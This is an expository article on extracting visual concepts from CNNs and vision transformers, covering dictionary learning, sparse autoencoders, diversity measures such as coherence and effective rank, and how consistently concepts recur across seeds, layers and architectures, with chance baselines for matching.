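# Learned Visual Concepts: How Diverse They Are and Whether They Recur Across Layers and Architectures

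## What a visual concept is and how one is extracted

Concept-based explanation is a branch of neural network research that describes what a trained vision network has learned as a set of visual patterns, called concepts, such as a curve, fur or a car wheel. In most current work, an algorithm finds the concepts in the network's internal activity, and people then try to name each one by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. People who want to rely on these concepts have reason to ask how diverse they are, meaning how much they differ from one another, and whether they recur in other layers or networks. The answers to both questions depend on what counts as a concept and when two concepts count as the same.

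### Activations and directions

A vision network processes an image in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its activations, from those the previous layer produced. The final layer produces the output, such as a score for each of a thousand object classes. The two main designs are the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the vision transformer (ViT). A CNN slides small filters over the image, so each number in an early layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. A ViT cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to pass information between all of them.

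Both designs produce activations as a grid of positions over the image, with a list of numbers at each position. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) stacks a CNN's activations for n images, with h × w positions each, into a single matrix with n × h × w rows. A ViT's patch activations can be stacked the same way. The choice of layer matters a good deal because early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and late layers mostly to objects and their parts.

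If a layer has d numbers per position, each list is a point in a d-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. The simplest hypothesis is that each axis, or neuron, represents one concept. Network Dissection, a method described in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024), builds on this idea by measuring how well the image regions that activate a single neuron overlap with regions that people have labelled. But many neurons fit no single label. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to parts of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own combination of neurons. This works as long as the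 features seldom appear together.

So researchers moved from single neurons to directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and an image contains the concept to the extent that its activations point that way. In an early version, the concept activation vector, a person collects pictures of, say, stripes and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two groups. The concept is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that activations are sums of a few directions from a large shared set. Most work in this area builds on it, including *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025). It remains a hypothesis, and Gupta and Narayanan list methods for concepts that no flat boundary separates.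 A search for single directions could miss such concepts or split them up.

A direction may not mean anything to a person. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, wrote that "A precise definition of a concept is not easy" and instead asked that examples of a concept make sense on their own, look alike, and matter for the network's prediction. Later work usually treats a direction as a concept even when nobody can name it.

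### One problem, several constraints

Concept activation vectors can only represent concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. Automatic extraction removes that limit. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main automatic methods all solve the same problem, known in signal processing as dictionary learning.

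Let A be the matrix of activations, with n rows (one per image or patch) and d columns. Extraction looks for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZD

The dictionary D has k rows, called atoms. Each atom is a direction in activation space that serves as one concept. Z holds the codes, and its entry in row i and column j is the amount of concept j in image i. The usual aim is to minimize the squared error ‖A − ZD‖².

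This factorization alone has infinitely many solutions. For any invertible k × k matrix M, the codes ZM and the dictionary M⁻¹D give exactly the same product as Z and D, but with different atoms. Selecting a solution requires further constraints, and Rocchi and colleagues write that the extraction methods "only differ in their constraints".

| Method | Codes Z | Dictionary D |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | a single 1 in each row, otherwise zeros | free; each atom ends up as the mean of a cluster |
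| Principal component analysis (PCA) | free, negative values allowed | atoms perpendicular to one another |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative values | no negative values |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | output of a small network, at most K non-zero values per row | free |

The first approach to extracting concepts was clustering. ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions. It runs every segment through the network separately, groups the segments by the distance between their activations, and discards outliers. For police vans, the important groups included the wheel and the police logo. Each segment belongs to exactly one group, so a segment that shows both a wheel and a logo has to go to one of them.

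PCA provably reconstructs the activations better than any other method with the same number of atoms. But its codes are dense, with nearly every concept present in every image and some present in negative amounts. PCA also selects for variance. Fel and colleagues point out that if every picture of a dog contains the dog's head, the head adds little variance and PCA may leave it out. Several later papers misleadingly classify ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, as PCA. Zhang and colleagues tried k-means, PCA and NMF, and found PCA the most faithful to the network's predictions, with NMF close behind. They chose NMF, partly because of how people performed with its concepts in an experiment.

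NMF represents every activation as a sum of parts, with none subtracted. The best-known example is *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which applied NMF to random crops of images that a CNN had classified as "chain saw". The atoms appeared to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. On most measures, NMF falls between the other two classical methods, PCA and k-means. On the CNN ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, and the share of zeros in the codes was 0, 44 and 95 per cent respectively. NMF requires non-negative activations. Many CNN layers meet this condition because they set negative values to zero, but ViT layers often do not, so researchers use relaxed variants such as semi-NMF for them.

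An SAE replaces the separate optimisation of Z with a small network. Its encoder multiplies an activation by a weight matrix, adds a constant for each concept, and applies a function that sets most entries to zero. Some versions keep only the K largest values (TopK), some apply a learned threshold to each concept (JumpReLU), and the plain version penalises the sum of the codes. The decoder is the dictionary D. The encoder and decoder are trained together by gradient descent on small batches, so the method can handle hundreds of millions of patches. It also allows k to be far larger than d. CRAFT might extract ten or twenty-five concepts for a class, while an SAE often has thousands, of which a few dozen or fewer are active on any one patch.

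*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared the families of methods on four large vision models. The SAEs reconstructed activations better than the classical methods at the same sparsity, but two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn quite different dictionaries. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is the right one. Rocchi and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that many dictionaries fit the same activations equally well.

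### Concepts for one class or for all

ACE, ICE and CRAFT extract a separate set of concepts for each class. CRAFT selects the images for a class by the network's prediction rather than the true label, so that its concepts also cover the network's mistakes. An SAE usually learns one dictionary from patches of all classes, so a single wheel concept can apply to both school buses and police vans. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of this kind.

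The number of concepts found depends on whether they are extracted separately for each class or for all classes together. Ten concepts for each of a thousand classes make ten thousand atoms, but grass may appear among them dozens of times, once for each kind of animal pictured on it. A dictionary shared across classes is less likely to contain such duplicates, but it may miss a detail that matters only within one class, because that detail contributes almost nothing to the total error. Comparing the sizes of two concept sets is therefore not very informative unless both come from the same kind of extraction.

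### Portability and recurrence

A method that runs on both CNNs and ViTs is portable, which papers often report as a strength. The two architectures can still learn different concepts, so portability does not establish that concepts recur across them.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, applied CRAFT's extraction procedure to a ResNet-50 and a small ViT, both trained on ImageNet photographs and about equally accurate. For the class "barbell", one of the ResNet's concepts responds to hands and arms lifting a bar. To look for this concept in the ViT, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its activity from the ViT's activations on the same image crops. The predictions were too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people. Although extraction worked in both networks, this concept appears to exist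 only in the ResNet.

The regression could use the ViT's whole layer, so the failure is not due to how the extraction divided up the ViT's activations. The concept may still exist in another layer of the ViT, or in a form that a linear regression cannot recover. A controlled experiment gives the method some support. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained one CNN on bird photographs in which a pink square tended to appear with one species, and a second CNN on photographs in which the square appeared at random. The first network had a pink-square concept, and its similarity score from the second network was about zero, as expected.

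### When two concepts count as the same

One of the two ways to compare concepts is by their directions, usually with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Both atoms must lie in the same activation space, as they do when two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same network. A cosine between directions from different networks has no meaning. As *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) explains, reordering a layer's neurons and rewiring their connections to match leaves the network's computation unchanged. Neuron 12 in one network therefore has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another, and the two layers may not even have the same number of neurons. Directions from different layers of one network can be compared only to the extent that the layers use their axes in the same way. *When Are Two SAE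 Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists language-model studies that match directions across layers.

The alternative is to run the same images through both networks, record how active each concept is on each image, and correlate the activity of the two concepts. This works between any two layers or networks, and correlation ignores differences of scale. Its weakness is that the result depends on the choice of images. If every picture with a wheel also shows a headlight, a wheel concept and a headlight concept will look the same. Small crops help because they separate parts that appear together in whole photographs. It is also not enough to compare only the images that activate each concept most. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two concepts can share these images while their activity on all the others is unrelated.

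A close match in direction also does not show that two concepts affect the network's output in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the ViT DINOv2, recommends reporting both the share of matched pairs with a high cosine similarity and the share that pass a test of their effect on the output.

### Matching whole sets, and the level of chance

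The concepts in a dictionary have no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their concepts. A simple method, best match, pairs each concept in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second, but several concepts may then be paired with the same one. One-to-one matching allows each concept to be used only once and maximizes the total similarity across pairs, a standard problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly.

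For example, suppose concept a₁ has similarity 0.9 to b₁ and 0.8 to b₂, while a₂ has 0.85 to b₁ and 0.1 to b₂. Best match pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, for an average similarity of 0.875. One-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for an average of 0.825. It doesn't use the closest pair, a₁ and b₁, because that would leave a₂ with b₂, at a similarity of 0.1.

Best match never scores lower than one-to-one matching. Li and colleagues suggest that a wide gap between the two scores might mean the networks use different numbers of filters for the same concept, such as six for human faces in one network and five in the other. Best match gives all six filters a good match, whereas one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated filter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features one-to-one between SAEs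 and found two separate groups: shared features with a close counterpart, and "orphans" without one.

Middling scores are harder to interpret. Longon and colleagues calculate that if a neuron in one network mixes n unrelated features in equal parts, and another network has a separate neuron for each feature, the correlation between the mixed neuron and any single one is at most 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. The same limit should apply when one dictionary keeps a concept whole and another splits it into three, so a score of 0.58 may mean that the dictionaries divide the same material differently, not that their concepts only partly resemble each other.

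Then there is luck. Pick the most similar of thousands of candidates and the result will be above zero even if the two sets have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive a bound for this effect when researchers search over pairs of layers, and the reasoning carries over to concepts. If chance similarities have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum of M of them is at most

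μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The growth with M is slow, and the spread matters more. Random directions in 768 dimensions, a common width for a ViT, have cosines with a spread of about 0.036, and the best of 16,384 will reach roughly 0.14. For correlations the number of images takes the place of the number of dimensions. With 100 images, the best of 16,384 unrelated concepts would correlate at nearly 0.4; with 10,000 images, at about 0.04. These figures assume bell-shaped activity. SAE codes are mostly zeros, and one coincidence on a single image can push a correlation far higher.

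A shuffled baseline avoids the need for such assumptions. It leaves the first network's activity as it is, puts the second network's images in random order, and repeats the entire comparison. This removes any true correspondence but preserves the number of candidates and the distribution of each concept's activity. Many shuffles give the range of scores that chance produces. Gröger and colleagues set every score below a high percentile of that range to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect score stays at 1. The shuffled runs must include the same selection step as the real one. If a study reports the best match, it must also take the best match after each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this for the maximum over all pairs of layers, applying the same shuffle to every layer of a network. The rule also applies to one-to-one matching, which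 picks the most favourable of many arrangements. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) scores the sparse features of two models under their best reordering and tests the result against the hypothesis that the features are independent.

Shuffling images doesn't change the cosine between two directions, so cosine scores have to be compared with those from random or untrained dictionaries instead. A score above the baseline shows only that two concepts are somehow related. Two concepts that both respond to outdoor scenes will easily score above it, though one may track sky and the other grass. A stricter baseline would shuffle images only within each class, so that a shared preference for certain classes no longer counts as a match.

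## Measures of diversity within one set of concepts

An SAE with 16,384 atoms may have found fewer than 16,384 different concepts, because some atoms may be near copies of others, some may never activate, and dozens may represent a single visual property. Researchers measure the diversity of the concepts in a dictionary in four main ways: by the angles between their directions, by how often they are active together, by the number of distinct meanings among them, and by how widely they vary in type, for instance in how many classes or pixels they cover. A dictionary that scores well on one of these measures can score badly on another.

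### Angles between directions

Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. If every atom Dᵢ has length 1,

coherence = max |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j

Coherence is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular and 1 if at least two of them lie on the same line. One duplicated pair among two million raises it to 1, so we can't tell from a high coherence how many duplicates there are.

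Two other measures use the dictionary's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which describe how far the atoms extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes, starting with the axis that most of them have in common. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues define

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Both estimate how many independent directions a dictionary contains. Dictionaries of three atoms show how they behave.

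| Three atoms | Coherence | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| all perpendicular | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| two identical, the third perpendicular to them | 1 | 1.5 | 1.97 |
| in one plane, 120 degrees apart | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row the singular values are √2, 1 and 0. As shares of their sum they are 0.586, 0.414 and 0, which gives an entropy of 0.678 and an effective rank of 1.97. The stable rank is 3/2, because the squared singular values add up to 3 and the largest is 2.

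The third row contains no duplicates, yet its effective rank is almost the same as the second row's. Its atoms lie in a plane, and neither kind of rank can exceed the number of dimensions. This limit matters for SAEs because they usually have more atoms than the layer has dimensions.

Fel and colleagues measured all three quantities for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts from DINOv2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The last row of the next table, added for comparison, gives the values calculated for 2,000 random directions.

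| Dictionary | Coherence | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.838 | 86.8 | 363 |
| TopK SAE | 0.728 | 141.6 | 372 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.560 | 128.0 | 371 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.999 | 5.4 | 186 |
| Convex NMF | 0.999 | 6.7 | 289 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.973 | 5.9 | 310 |
| Random directions | about 0.2 | about 290 | over 700 |

Convex NMF and the relaxed archetypal SAE both keep their atoms at or near weighted averages of real activations. The archetypal dictionary's stable rank is 24 times lower than the TopK SAE's, but its effective rank is only 17 per cent lower. A low stable rank is poor evidence of duplication, because stable rank depends heavily on the largest singular value, and a component shared by all the atoms can make that value very large. If every pair of atoms had a cosine of just 0.17, the stable rank would be 5.9, however much the atoms differed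 otherwise.

Fel and colleagues treat a low rank as desirable because it may indicate hierarchy or concepts built from simpler ones. The low-rank dictionaries in the table also change least between seeds. Someone who wants diversity would have to treat a high rank as better in both rank columns. By that standard, the random directions, which have no meaning, score best on all three measures.

### Concepts that are active together

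Two concepts with perpendicular directions may be active on exactly the same patches. Their overlap can be measured simply, as the number of patches on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Low overlap is weak evidence that two concepts differ in meaning, because most SAE concepts are rare. If two unrelated concepts are each active on 1 per cent of patches, their overlap will be about 0.005 by chance.

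Fel and colleagues use a coarser quantity, connectivity. In ZᵀZ, where Z holds the codes for k concepts, the entry in row i and column j is above zero if concepts i and j are both active on at least one patch. Connectivity is

1 − (number of non-zero entries in ZᵀZ) / k²

According to this formula, the measure is the share of concept pairs that are never active together. The accompanying text describes the opposite, with a high score meaning that many concepts can combine. The TopK SAE scored 0.002 and semi-NMF 0.243, so the two readings lead to opposite conclusions about which dictionary combines its concepts more freely. The formula's reading is more plausible. With 90 per cent of the codes at zero, each patch activates about 200 of the 2,000 concepts, and so about 20,000 of the two million possible pairs. Over millions of patches, nearly every pair should occur at least once. The measure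 also treats a pair that occurs once by chance the same as one that occurs a million times, so it will tend to fall as the number of patches grows.

Negative interference adds up how much concepts cancel each other when they are active together but point in partly opposite directions. Such a pair has a low signed cosine, so it can look diverse even though much of what the two atoms add to the reconstruction is lost. The score was 135.7 for the TopK SAE and 0.012 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. It grows with the amount of data, so it is only useful for comparing dictionaries on the same images.

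### Counting distinct meanings

The first large attempt to count meanings, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), examined individual neurons. Bau and colleagues ran CNNs on Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled more than a thousand kinds of object, part, scene, material, texture and colour, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions that produced the top 0.5 per cent of its activity. They then divided the area these regions shared with each label's regions by the total area the two covered. A neuron counts as a detector for the label with the highest ratio if that ratio exceeds 0.04. The measure of a layer's diversity is the number of different labels among its detectors, which they call its unique detectors, so ten neurons that detect the same label count once. The cut-off is low, but Bau and colleagues found that other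 cut-offs gave the same ranking of networks.

In AlexNet, an early CNN, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth and last layer. Among the last convolutional layers of different networks, ResNet's had the most unique detectors, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on photographs of places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. The training task also affected the concepts. A network trained to colour in black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors. Three networks that differed only in their random initialisation had similar counts, although similar counts don't imply the same concepts. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), added DenseNet and again found wide variation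 between architectures.

Some of the difference between architectures may come from width, since a layer with more neurons has more chances to match a label. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768, the number of unique detectors rose substantially while accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons added few more detectors. Width can't be the whole explanation, because GoogLeNet's last layers are wider than VGG's, but GoogLeNet scored lower.

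Broden has too few words for simple patterns, so its count probably understates the diversity of early layers and biases comparisons with later ones. Bau and colleagues asked people whether the automatic labels described what a neuron responded to, using only neurons that people had been able to interpret. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent respectively.

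The rotation test in the same paper is the clearest demonstration that geometry and meaning are separate. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 randomly rotated axes. The rest of the network can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and its predictions can stay exactly the same. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. But the rotated axes are still perpendicular, so coherence is 0 and both ranks are 256, before and after the rotation.

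Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, replaced the count with a distance. They score how well each neuron matches every word in a list and give the neuron a position in a space of word meanings, close to the words that fit it best. The positions of the words come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their anchor distance is

(1/|A|) Σₐ minⱼ ‖uⱼ − f(a)‖

where A is the list of words, f(a) is the position of word a, and uⱼ is the position of neuron j. It is the average distance from a word to the nearest neuron, so a lower value means better coverage of the list. A ResNet-18 trained normally on scenes scored 0.38. The same network trained at too high a learning rate, which reached only 3 per cent accuracy, scored 0.47.

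Unlike a count, the distance takes near matches into account, so a neuron for sofas also brings the network closer to the word "armchair". But adding neurons can never increase the distance, so the measure favours wide networks. The distance also depends on a setting that controls how many words influence a neuron's position. At one value of this setting, the distance barely changed during training, and Khan and colleagues chose the value at which it varied most. Scores from different set-ups are therefore hard to compare.

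Khan and colleagues also trained networks to reduce the anchor distance directly. In ResNet-18, the distance fell from 0.39 to 0.36, and the number of interpretable neurons (those that matched some word well enough) rose from about 106 to 148. In ResNet-50, the distance fell from 0.31 to 0.27, but the number of interpretable neurons dropped from about 544 to 361. This could have happened if the network lost many neurons for words it already covered and gained a few for words it didn't. Or the training may have improved the score without improving the concepts much, which is a common problem when a measure becomes a training target.

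All label-based measures leave out concepts that aren't on their list of labels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found consistent concepts for ship masts and for the white blaze on a dog's face, neither of which was in a standard set of part annotations. They also found a separate concept for a minivan's windows, a finer division than the annotators had used.

One way around this is to make images whose contents are fully known. Fel and colleagues assembled collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, and extracted as many atoms as there were objects. For each object, they picked the atom and activity threshold that best predicted its presence. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE reached 81 per cent accuracy and an archetypal SAE 95 per cent. Always answering "absent" would be right about 70 per cent of the time, because most objects are missing from any given collage, so the TopK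 SAE was only about 11 points above that baseline. The test also lets one atom serve for two objects, so a high score doesn't strictly require a separate concept for each object.

### Range of classes and sizes

A set of concepts can also be diverse in kind, with some that belong to one class and others that many classes have in common. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure this with label entropy. If p(l) is the share of a concept's total activity that falls on images of class l, then

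H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

A concept's entropy H is 0 if the concept is active for only one class, and log 1,000, or about 6.9, if it is equally active for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exponential, exp(H), gives the equivalent number of equally active classes, so an entropy of 3 corresponds to about 20 classes.

SAE concepts from a DenseNet, which is a CNN, and from a small ViT included both low and high label entropy, even in late layers. At the low end, a fox-head concept was active for two classes, so its entropy was at most 0.69. Concepts for animal eyes, fur and white shirts were spread over many classes. In the DenseNet, an earlier block had a larger share of high-entropy concepts, as one would expect if early layers represent colours and textures that occur everywhere. This shift was reported only for the DenseNet. The SAE settings may explain part of it, since the SAE for the final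 block allowed 16 active concepts per position and those for the earlier blocks allowed 32.

A concept's spatial size is measured here as the number of pixels needed to account for 80 per cent of its positive attribution, averaged over images. Attribution is each pixel's contribution to the concept's activity. Sizes varied widely in both early and late layers of the DenseNet and the ViT. The DenseNet had a small bicycle-helmet concept in a late layer, and the ViT had a large wood-texture concept in an early one. So concepts in later layers are not always larger than those in earlier layers. A method that extracts concepts from crops of one fixed size would probably miss this range.

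Label entropy depends on how the dataset defines its classes. ImageNet has roughly 120 classes for dog breeds, so a dog-nose concept that is equally active for all of them has an entropy of 4.8, although most people would say it belongs to one animal. A concept that is active on random images and a widely useful one both score close to the maximum of 6.9. Neither entropy nor size detects duplicates, because copying every atom in a dictionary ten times would leave the shape of both distributions unchanged.

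### One concept in many pieces

Extraction methods can also divide a single concept among several atoms. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that this often happens because one direction cannot fully represent a concept. They define a concept as a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions (two directions, for example, span a plane). They find concepts by clustering activations that lie in a common subspace.

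To compare methods fairly, they asked how many concepts each needed to explain the same amount of a ResNet-50's decision. The network's final layer scores a class by multiplying the activations by a list of weights, w. If w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all the concepts, their completeness score is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

On ten ImageNet classes, reaching a completeness of 0.5 took an average of 4.8 multi-dimensional concepts per class, compared with 146.7 for PCA, whose concepts are single directions.

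That ratio describes how many concepts a person has to look at. It doesn't show that the multi-dimensional description is more economical, because its concepts averaged 44 dimensions each and together used about 210, more than PCA did. When Vielhaben and colleagues used k-means for the clustering step, they needed only 2.7 concepts, with about 75 dimensions each, but these covered broad areas of the image and were hard to tell apart.

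They also measured the distance between concepts, on a scale where 0 means two subspaces line up and 1.57 (a right angle in radians) means they are perpendicular. PCA scored 1.57 because its concepts are perpendicular by construction. Their own method scored 1.19 and the k-means version 0.83. But only one PCA concept per class was strongly active, and the rest hardly responded to anything. In a picture of a golden retriever, the methods with perpendicular concepts failed to separate the dog's head from its fur, while the method with the lower distance score separated them. A head and a furry body have a lot in common, and requiring concepts to be perpendicular doesn't allow for that overlap.

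*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes feature splitting in SAEs, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general atom with several specialised ones, such as separate atoms for question marks, full stops and commas in place of one for punctuation. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines splitting as the case where the inputs that activate the general atom are roughly the union of those that activate the specialised ones, and these sets of inputs barely overlap. Measuring only how often atoms activate together therefore makes split atoms look diverse.

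In feature absorption, the general atom remains in the dictionary but stops responding to some examples of its concept. Suppose a dictionary has an atom for dogs and a perpendicular one for what distinguishes poodles from other dogs. A poodle then activates both. The SAE can instead tilt the poodle atom until it also contains the dog direction, and no longer activate the dog atom on poodles. It then reconstructs poodles just as well with one active concept instead of two, so the training objective favors the change.

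Absorption moves two of the diversity measures in opposite directions. If poodles make up a tenth of the dog patches, absorption lowers the overlap between the two atoms from 0.1 to 0, which looks like an improvement. If the dog and poodle components are equally large, it raises the cosine between the atoms from 0 to 0.71, which looks like duplication. The dog atom also becomes a less reliable indicator of where the dogs are. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as versions of the same problem, which it measures by how much of a concept's signal ends up in a second atom.

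*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that splitting a feature into finer ones may reflect structure that the network really has, or may only improve the SAE's score on its training objective. It reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise as dictionaries get wider and sparser. Those rates come from a language-model task about the first letters of words, so vision models may not have similar ones.

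Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured duplicates in vision models more directly. In *Beyond SAEs*, they compared seven extraction methods on two vision models and two language models, and recorded the share of each dictionary's atoms that were neither dead nor duplicated. This share is more useful than coherence because it reflects how many atoms are redundant. Their own method computes the codes for each activation separately instead of using an encoder. They found that this alone could still let several atoms converge on similar directions, so they added a penalty for high cosine similarity between atoms that are active on the same input. The penalty does not apply to similar atoms that are active on different inputs. This preserves fine distinctions, such as between the ears of two breeds that never appear together, but it would also leave true duplicates in place if the two copies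 were active on different images.

Fel and colleagues give a visual example of the same problem. They compared the five most important concepts for rabbits in two dictionaries from DINOv2. The relaxed archetypal SAE had separate concepts for the ears, face, body and paws, whereas the TopK SAE's concepts were less distinct. The TopK dictionary still scored better on the geometric measures, with lower coherence and higher ranks, but the visual comparison covers only one class.

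### Diversity without noise

Different directions can have the same label. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of small images, Khan and colleagues found 15 neurons in the last block whose best label was a dog. Each neuron is a separate axis of the activation space, so their directions are all perpendicular. The neurons may be duplicates, or they may respond to different parts or poses that the available labels don't cover. It isn't possible to tell which from the angles or labels alone, but comparing the neurons' activity on many images of dogs would help.

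Noise is harder to deal with, because random directions score well on most of these measures. An experiment by Choi and colleagues shows that trained dictionaries can be close to random. They built artificial activations from known directions, trained SAEs on them with the correct number of atoms, and matched the learned atoms to the true directions. With 3,072 true directions in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine of 0.98 with their counterparts. With 12,288 true directions, the average was 0.18, while the best of 12,288 random directions would reach about 0.14. That dictionary still explained about 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the angles between its atoms could still look normal.

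Diversity scores therefore need a check on whether each concept is meaningful. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose a consistency score that doesn't require labels. For every image that activates a concept, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels responsible. They then calculate how similar these averages are across images, giving more weight to images that activate the concept strongly, and subtract the score of a concept that picks out random regions. The subtraction makes a large difference for some methods. Random regions scored 0.0005 when the images came from all of ImageNet but 0.40 when they came from a single class, so class-specific concepts would have inflated scores without it. A limitation is that the score relies on DINOv2's features, so a concept that a network has learned but DINOv2 lacks may look like noise.

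Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared ways to choose a diverse handful of good candidates to show someone, for models that first predict a few concepts and then use them to predict a label. They tried a greedy method, which keeps adding the candidate furthest from those already chosen, with four measures of distance, and a clustering method with two. On artificial data with seven valid sets of concepts, the greedy method found six with two of the distances, five with a third, and only one with cosine. Clustering also found only one. As printed, the greedy method's selection rule maximises cosine similarity as if it were a distance, which would favour near copies and may explain its result with cosine.

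When finding single concepts instead of whole sets, clustering did slightly better, with 11 of 15 against 9. On hospital records, every method found the same four of five concepts. Brown and colleagues concluded that no distance measure was clearly best. They didn't test images. The choice of measure could matter more there, because there would be thousands of candidates, many of them near duplicates.

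## Repeated extraction from the same network

The simplest test of recurrence keeps the network, the layer and the images fixed and runs the extraction again with a new seed. If a concept doesn't return, there is little reason to expect it in another layer or network, where the activations also differ. Repeated extraction also sets a rough ceiling for later comparisons. Suppose two dictionaries from one layer have an average similarity of 0.55, and dictionaries from two different networks have 0.50. Variation between extraction runs could explain most of the gap from a perfect score, so the networks may have learned nearly the same concepts. The same ceiling applies when comparing a dictionary trained jointly on several networks with one trained on a single network.

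If a concept appears in one extraction run but not in a second, it may be an artefact that the network never used, or it may be real and the second run divided the same activations differently.

### How much changes with the seed

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues compare two dictionaries D and D′ of k atoms each, with every atom scaled to length 1, and define

stability(D, D′) = max (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ (Dᵢ · D′π(i))

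The maximum is over all one-to-one matchings π and all choices of signs sᵢ = ±1, so an atom can match its exact opposite. This makes the score lenient for SAEs whose codes can't be negative, because an atom and its opposite then respond to different images. A score of 1 means that every concept has an exact counterpart in the other run. Two sets of 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score a little over 0.1.

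The experiment used four runs that differed only in their seed. The results below are for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and 90 per cent of the codes at zero.

| Dictionary | Stability | Variance explained | Coherence | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.560 | 371 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 | 372 |
| Plain SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.838 | 363 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.999 | 186 |
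| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 | 310 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.999 | 289 |

The two factorisation methods return almost the same dictionary when the seed changes, but leave a third or more of the variance unexplained. The TopK and JumpReLU SAEs explain about 90 per cent of the variance, but their dictionaries change a great deal. Only the archetypal SAE does well on both stability and variance explained. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the training images instead of the seed gave similar results.

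### What an average of 0.5 means

Fel and colleagues take a stability near 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the concepts remain and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. But stability is an average, so a value near 0.5 can't establish that split. Here are two dictionaries of four concepts, each compared with a second run.

| Similarities of the matched pairs | Mean | Pairs above 0.7 |
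|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

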